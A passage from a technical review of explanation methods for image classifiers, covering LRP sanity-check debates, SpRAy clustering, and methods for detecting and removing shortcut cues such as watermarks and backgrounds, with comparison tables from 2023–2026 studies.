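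Negative shares can prevent this convergence. The basic rule does not converge in this way, and neither does DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments. Larger values of α and β avoided the problem in some networks but made the maps noisy. PatternAttribution, the variant that removes suppressors in linear models, failed too.

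This weakens some earlier findings more than others, depending on the model. The Fisher vector classifier has only a few stages, so it lacks the long chain of matrices that would erase the difference between classes, and the objection largely does not apply to the source-tag result. The brain scan study used the positive-part rule on a deeper network, so some of the relevance at the edge of the brain may reflect the strong edge itself. However, that study's main evidence did not come from heatmaps.

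### The dispute over the test

Several of LRP's developers replied that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two objections. The first is that the usual similarity measure rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they count as very different, which is the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, and this may be one reason why they do well.

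Their second objection is that scrambling the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass matter, so a good map should give it little relevance both before and after the scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, the network's outputs remained correlated after the researchers scrambled one layer. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. They prove that when the weights are random and one set of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, the weaker set has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron above.

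They also ran an alternative test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they blurred the most relevant regions and measured how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation test had ranked the two groups the other way round.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights do, and conclude that the test should be pass or fail. That seems right, but it does not answer the argument about matrices. A rule that gives "cat" and "dog" the same map has lost information about the class, however one measures similarity. The blurring test may not detect this loss, because in a picture with one prominent object, a map of that object will do well whichever class the network predicts. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through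 Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes both results to these methods filtering out negative signals in the backward pass, which aligns the map with the input. The map can then highlight the regions that matter while remaining insensitive to the weights.

Other researchers found that the outcome depends on how one runs the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling, but the results varied with how the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Networks trained on different objects produced visibly different maps, each highlighting the right object, and even guided backpropagation passed. This is encouraging for audits, because an auditor wants heatmaps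 to distinguish between models that rely on different parts of the same picture.

### Testing a cluster

SpRAy calculates its clusters from the heatmaps alone, so if the LRP rule misses a cue, no cluster will reflect it. If the heatmaps mostly follow edges in the photographs, the clusters will too. An analyst could check for this by running SpRAy on a copy of the network with scrambled weights. Clusters that appear in both analyses probably come from the photographs, although Binder and colleagues' results suggest that some overlap is normal.

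What clustering does offer is a pattern that recurs in many images, and so a hypothesis that is specific enough to test. Suppose a cluster of heatmaps highlights a watermark that partly covers the object. In idealised form, the three explanations for it predict different things:

| Explanation | How often the watermark occurs | Adding a complete watermark to other images | Erasing only the part beside the object |
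|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | More often in one class | Raises that class's score | Lowers that class's score |
| Suppressor | Equally in all classes | Changes little | Disturbs the prediction |
| Visual prominence only | Any frequency | Changes little | Changes little |

Analysts normally apply SpRAy to one class at a time, so they have to examine the other classes separately to fill in the second column. The edits also need a control, such as erasing an equally large patch elsewhere. A real network may use the same watermark partly as a shortcut and partly as a suppressor. The size of each effect is then more informative than whether the effect exists.

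## Removing a shortcut, and how well spectral relevance analysis labels the data for it

Correcting a model tests a diagnosis on a whole dataset, whereas editing a watermark out of a photograph tests it on only one image. If a network tells cows from camels by the background, making it ignore the background should raise its accuracy on cows on sand and camels on grass. A rise shows that the network had been using the background and can also recognise the animals in some other way.

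Extra training can raise accuracy for unrelated reasons, so the test needs a control, such as the comparison networks in the SpRAy audit of ImageNet. A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the diagnosis may have been wrong, the correction may have missed the cue, or the network may never have learned a valid feature to use instead. Accuracy on an ordinary test set is also an unreliable measure of success, because it can fall after a successful correction if the test images contain the cue.

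### Finding the direction of a cue

Several correction methods start by computing a concept direction for the cue in one layer of the network. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate images with the cue from images without it, then take the classifier's weights as the direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, show that noise can turn these weights away from the true direction.

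The reason is the same as for suppressor variables. Suppose one neuron's activation is q + η and another's is η, where q is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and η is noise. Adding the cue to an image changes the two activations by (1, 0). But the best classifier subtracts the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees off. The alternative is to use the covariance between the activations a and the confounder label:

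v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

For a yes-or-no cue, this is the mean activation with the cue minus the mean activation without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), which is correct.

All the images should come from one class. In the cow-and-camel collection, nearly all the photographs with sand show camels, so if both classes were included, the difference between the sand and grass averages would mostly be a mixture of background and animal.

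Dreyer and colleagues tested both kinds of direction with three planted cues: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin photographs. They added each cue to images and measured the average change in VGG-16's activations. The cosine similarity between this change and the direction was over 0.9 for the covariance method and under 0.6 for the linear classifiers. Heatmaps of where each direction responded looked about equally good for all the methods, so a convincing heatmap did not guarantee an accurate direction.

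### Projection and its limits

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) inserts a step into the network that gives every image the same amount of the cue. If v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of images without the cue, the new activation is

a′ = a − ((a − z) · v) v.

Suppose one neuron responds to a source tag and another to a horse. A tagged photograph has activations (5, 3), and the untagged average is (1, 3). Correcting along the right direction, (1, 0), gives (1, 3), which removes the tag's extra signal and keeps all of the horse's signal. Correcting along (0.8, 0.6) instead gives (2.44, 1.08), which leaves more than a third of the tag's extra signal and removes nearly two-thirds of the horse's signal.

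P-ClArC works without further training if the remaining features are enough for the task. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* cautions that P-ClArC only suppresses the cue and will not make the model generalise better, since the network cannot adapt its weights to use other features. Augmentative ClArC uses the same formula but instead sets z to the mean of the images with the cue. Every image then appears to contain the cue, and further training stops the network from using it to predict one class.

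The same paper applied P-ClArC to a network that classified skin lesions. In the training data, coloured plasters appeared next to some harmless moles and nowhere else. Adding the plaster direction to the activations of a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection reversed almost all of this drop. The test is partly circular because the same direction is used to cause the drop and to reverse it. At the input layer, where the direction did not represent plasters properly, projection still raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83.

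A network that classified faces as male or female is a more realistic example. It used shirt collars as a sign that a person was a man. The researchers computed the collar direction from photographs of men, and it also captured uncovered ears. After projection, the relevance of the collar fell in photographs of men but not reliably in photographs of women, the group the shortcut harmed. The share of wrong predictions that P-ClArC corrected was larger than the share of right predictions it made wrong, but 94% of the predictions had been right to begin with, so overall accuracy fell.

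### Penalising sensitivity to the cue

Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, changes the network's weights instead. During further training, it adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)².

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the activations a, m selects the classes to correct, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each activation, so its product with v gives the sensitivity to adding a little of the cue. If the horse score is 3a₁ + 2a₂ and v is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Training pushes the 3 towards zero. It leaves the layers that compute a unchanged, because otherwise the cue's direction could change.

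The choice of which classes to correct matters when a cue is a shortcut for one class but a proper feature of another, as grass is for "cow" and "lawn". RR-ClArC can correct "cow" alone, whereas P-ClArC removes grass for every class.

An inaccurate direction also causes problems here. With v = (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is zero for the "horse" score 3a₁ − 4a₂, which depends on the tag as much as before and decreases when a horse is present. Only the classification loss would work against such a solution. The penalty also covers only small changes, so a network can be insensitive to a slightly fainter tag and still change its answer when the tag disappears.

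### Generating the missing images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds training images of the kind the collection lacks, using counterfactual images and a teacher who knows the subject.

1. A generative model alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer. For a cow on grass, it might replace the grass with sand, and the classifier then answers "camel".
2. The teacher decides whether the class has really changed. The altered picture still shows a cow.
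3. If the class has not changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label, here as a cow on sand. If the class has changed, the picture is discarded.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

The teacher needs no confounder labels and does not have to suspect a cue in advance. Developers can decide when to stop by tracking feedback accuracy, the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Feedback accuracy should rise as the classifier comes to depend on the animal, because the generator then has to alter the animal to change the classifier's prediction.

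Two common methods do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid feature but gives it too little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network, gives more weight to groups with high loss, and uses strong regularisation to reduce memorisation of the rare examples.

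DFR and the ClArC methods need confounder labels for some of the images, and Group DRO needs them for all the training and validation images. SpRAy is one way to get those labels without inspecting every image.

### A comparison on nine dataset variants

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods in April 2026, using both true confounder labels and labels from SpRAy. They used five image collections.

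| Collection | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

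All the datasets except Follicles came in two variants. In the symmetric variant, the groups had the same proportions as in the cow-and-camel example, with two groups of 1% each. In the asymmetric variant, only one group was 1%, and the confounder was evenly split in the other class. Each of these eight variants had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a 1% group had eight for training and two for validation. Follicles had 1,507 images in total and a weaker, natural imbalance.

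The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on each variant. On symmetric Squares, the network reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, but on a balanced test set its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. It had classified every training image correctly, even those in the small groups, so it had memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. The networks for Blond depended less on their confounder, with worst-group accuracies of 38% and 41%. This fits simplicity bias, since gender is harder to recognise than a bright background.

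The table gives each network's average group accuracy on the test images before correction, then the change in percentage points after each correction with true labels. CFKD used no confounder labels.

| Variant | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
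| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
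| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7% | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both target a direction computed for the background cue, so their gains on Squares are good evidence that the networks had relied on it. CFKD gave the best result on six of the nine variants. On asymmetric Camelyon17, however, it did not improve average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, who could not find out what had gone wrong.

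A method can raise average accuracy and still perform poorly on one group. On asymmetric Smiling, P-ClArC raised average accuracy to 65.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 14.3%, compared with 65.4% for RR-ClArC and 84.4% for CFKD.

The experiment put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, which left DFR almost no error to learn from. DFR worked well on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO may also have had too little error to learn from, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already trained instead of using it from the start.

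The methods also differ in how much computation they need. P-ClArC took a minute or two of further training, while RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the data and Group DRO more than 1,000. CFKD needed the most computation because it has to generate so many images.

### How good SpRAy's labels were

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine variants. It failed on both versions of Blond, on symmetric Camelyon17 and on one version of Smiling. According to the paper's text, the researchers dropped the symmetric version of Smiling, but the tables report results for that version and none for the asymmetric one, so the text is probably wrong.

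Each cell below gives average group accuracy with true labels, followed by the figure with SpRAy's labels.

| Variant | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
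| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

On average, Group DRO performed about one percentage point worse with SpRAy's labels, and the other methods between three and four points worse. Most corrections still helped, although RR-ClArC made the Follicles network worse. The averages include only the variants on which SpRAy succeeded. On the other four, a developer who depended on SpRAy could not have used any of these methods.

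SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy labeled 30 of the unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of those 30 had one. On asymmetric Camelyon17, nine of the 11 cancer images that SpRAy assigned to the rarer hospital came from there. For healthy tissue, where the hospitals were equally common, only about two-thirds of the labels were right.

Even the successes took a lot of work. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. The most important setting was the layer that supplied the relevance scores. An intermediate layer gave the clearest clusters for Squares, while one of the last two layers usually worked best for the other collections. The researchers knew which cue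 they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have reproduced their results.

### Why SpRAy failed

Delzer and Bender expected SpRAy to do better on the Smiling watermark, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had used it to recover a source tag. But the source tag was either present or absent, whereas the watermark was on every face and varied continuously in opacity. A faint watermark can also blend into the image. Gender is harder still, because a network can recognise it from many features, such as beards, make-up and chin shape, so the heatmaps may not look alike.

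The small groups made this worse. Ten images, counting training and validation together, may be too varied to share a recognisable pattern of relevance. The network had also memorised most of the rare training images, so their heatmaps may partly show the details it relied on to memorise each one. This would make the heatmaps even less alike, though Delzer and Bender do not discuss the possibility.

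How convincing the heatmaps looked was a poor guide to the quality of the clusters. Some easily readable heatmaps of faces gave useless clusters, while messier ones for Squares gave excellent clusters. The researchers suggest that relevance has to be consistent within each group and differ between groups, whether or not a person can interpret it.

SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planted. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric variant all of them happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped these images together instead of separating the hospitals by colour. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour, which the researchers think was linked to hair colour in their small sample.

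These results are failures at labeling a particular confounder, but they may be successes at discovering unknown shortcuts, which is what SpRAy was designed for. The study doesn't show whether they are, because the researchers had no true labels for the unexpected cues and did not test whether the networks depended on them.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

Delzer and Bender mostly chose each correction method's settings by average group accuracy on the validation images. When a small group has only two images, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A search through hundreds of settings can therefore pick a poor model that happened to get those two images right.

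This explains several odd results. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did seven points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets were nearly identical. On Follicles, P-ClArC also did better with SpRAy's labels, at 78.3% compared with 76.6% for the true ones. A different type of concept direction, computed from the true labels, would have reached 81.1%, but the 76.6% model was selected because it did better on the validation images.

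Bad labels in the validation set can do more harm than bad labels in the training set. With SpRAy's labels for symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC produced one model that would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, so the concept direction was good enough. But that model ranked only twelfth on the mislabelled validation images, and the researchers had to choose the top-ranked one.

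The comparison also used only one network design, one network per variant and, for Follicles, about 150 test images, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### Correction without naming the cue

Nobody can label data for a shortcut they haven't identified. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a model from someone else and has only images on which explanations reveal no problem. In their example, the model uses copyright tags to recognise horses, but the user's photographs have no tags. Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation, makes the network less responsive to input features in general while preserving the strategies that appear in the explanations the user has checked. In practice, it weakens parts of the network instead of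 deleting them.

This is a sensible precaution when the user's images cover the task well. If they don't, the method could also weaken valid features that are missing from those images. The user never learns which cue the model had been using.

CFKD can reveal the cue during the correction, because the altered images show what the classifier responds to. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), the generator initially changed watermarks, make-up and follicle size. After the correction, it changed facial expressions, hair colour and the cells inside the follicle, which are the features that define the classes. This is direct evidence that the classifiers had changed their strategy.

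CFKD's scores are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they appear. Bender helped develop the method, and the 2026 comparison repeats the five CFKD scores that the 2025 paper reported for the same variants, so it is not an independent replication. Other methods' scores were less stable. DFR's score on symmetric Camelyon17 fell from 71.9% in the 2025 paper to 63.2% in 2026, while its score on Follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%.

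The "expert" in these comparisons was also a second network, which the researchers had trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it instead. The network stands in for a person. The 2026 study generated four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 for most variants, and a person spending five seconds on each would need about five and a half hours to judge them.

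Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation. The human improved the classifier, though less than the network did. As a control, they used a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The benefit therefore came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

CFKD also improved accuracy when the data contained no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the teacher correcting other, unknown confounders. A higher score after CFKD is therefore less specific evidence about one cue than a higher score after projecting out that cue's direction.

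CFKD can work even when a group is completely empty, as when no cow in the collection stands on sand. DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without the cue. But CFKD's results depend heavily on the generator. On symmetric Squares, it reached 94.5% with the generator the researchers recommend, 88.1% with another and 51.1% with two others, which is no improvement. Gains were also smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised their average group accuracy from 67.9% to 70.6% when UNI was trained further and from 70.6% to 75.2% when it was not.

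### Cleaning the training images

A correction to one model does not protect the next model trained on the same data. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, use explanations to remove the cue from the images themselves. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary, such as short pen strokes, plus a remainder:

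x = Σ α_j d_j + remainder,

where d_j is a pattern and α_j is its weight in this image. LRP then divides each pixel's relevance among the patterns in proportion to how much of the pixel's value they supply. If a pixel has a value of 1 and a relevance of 2, and a digit's stroke supplies 0.7 of the value and a watermark 0.3, the stroke receives 1.4 and the watermark 0.6. A heatmap of pixels could not separate the two where they overlap.

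The researchers added a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every handwritten 6 in a training set. They trained networks on these images and ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance lay on the watermark. They subtracted the highest-ranked patterns from the images, then trained new networks and tested them on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class.

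| Watermark | Patterns removed for the best result | Gap to a network trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 0.2 points |

An alternative is to remove pixels in order of their LRP relevance on the watermark. This worked best when 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels were deleted, and it left grey patches with sharp edges. Methods that split the image into waves or wavelets distorted the digits, and on the stripe and the dotted line they did no better than leaving the images alone.

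This is a strong result for removing a known cue from simple images. The researchers gave the program the watermark's exact location, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could have found it. They also used accuracy on the test digits to identify the best number of patterns to remove. If a developer had no test set in which the watermark was equally common in every class, they would need another way to decide when to stop, and removing too many patterns would start to erase the digits.
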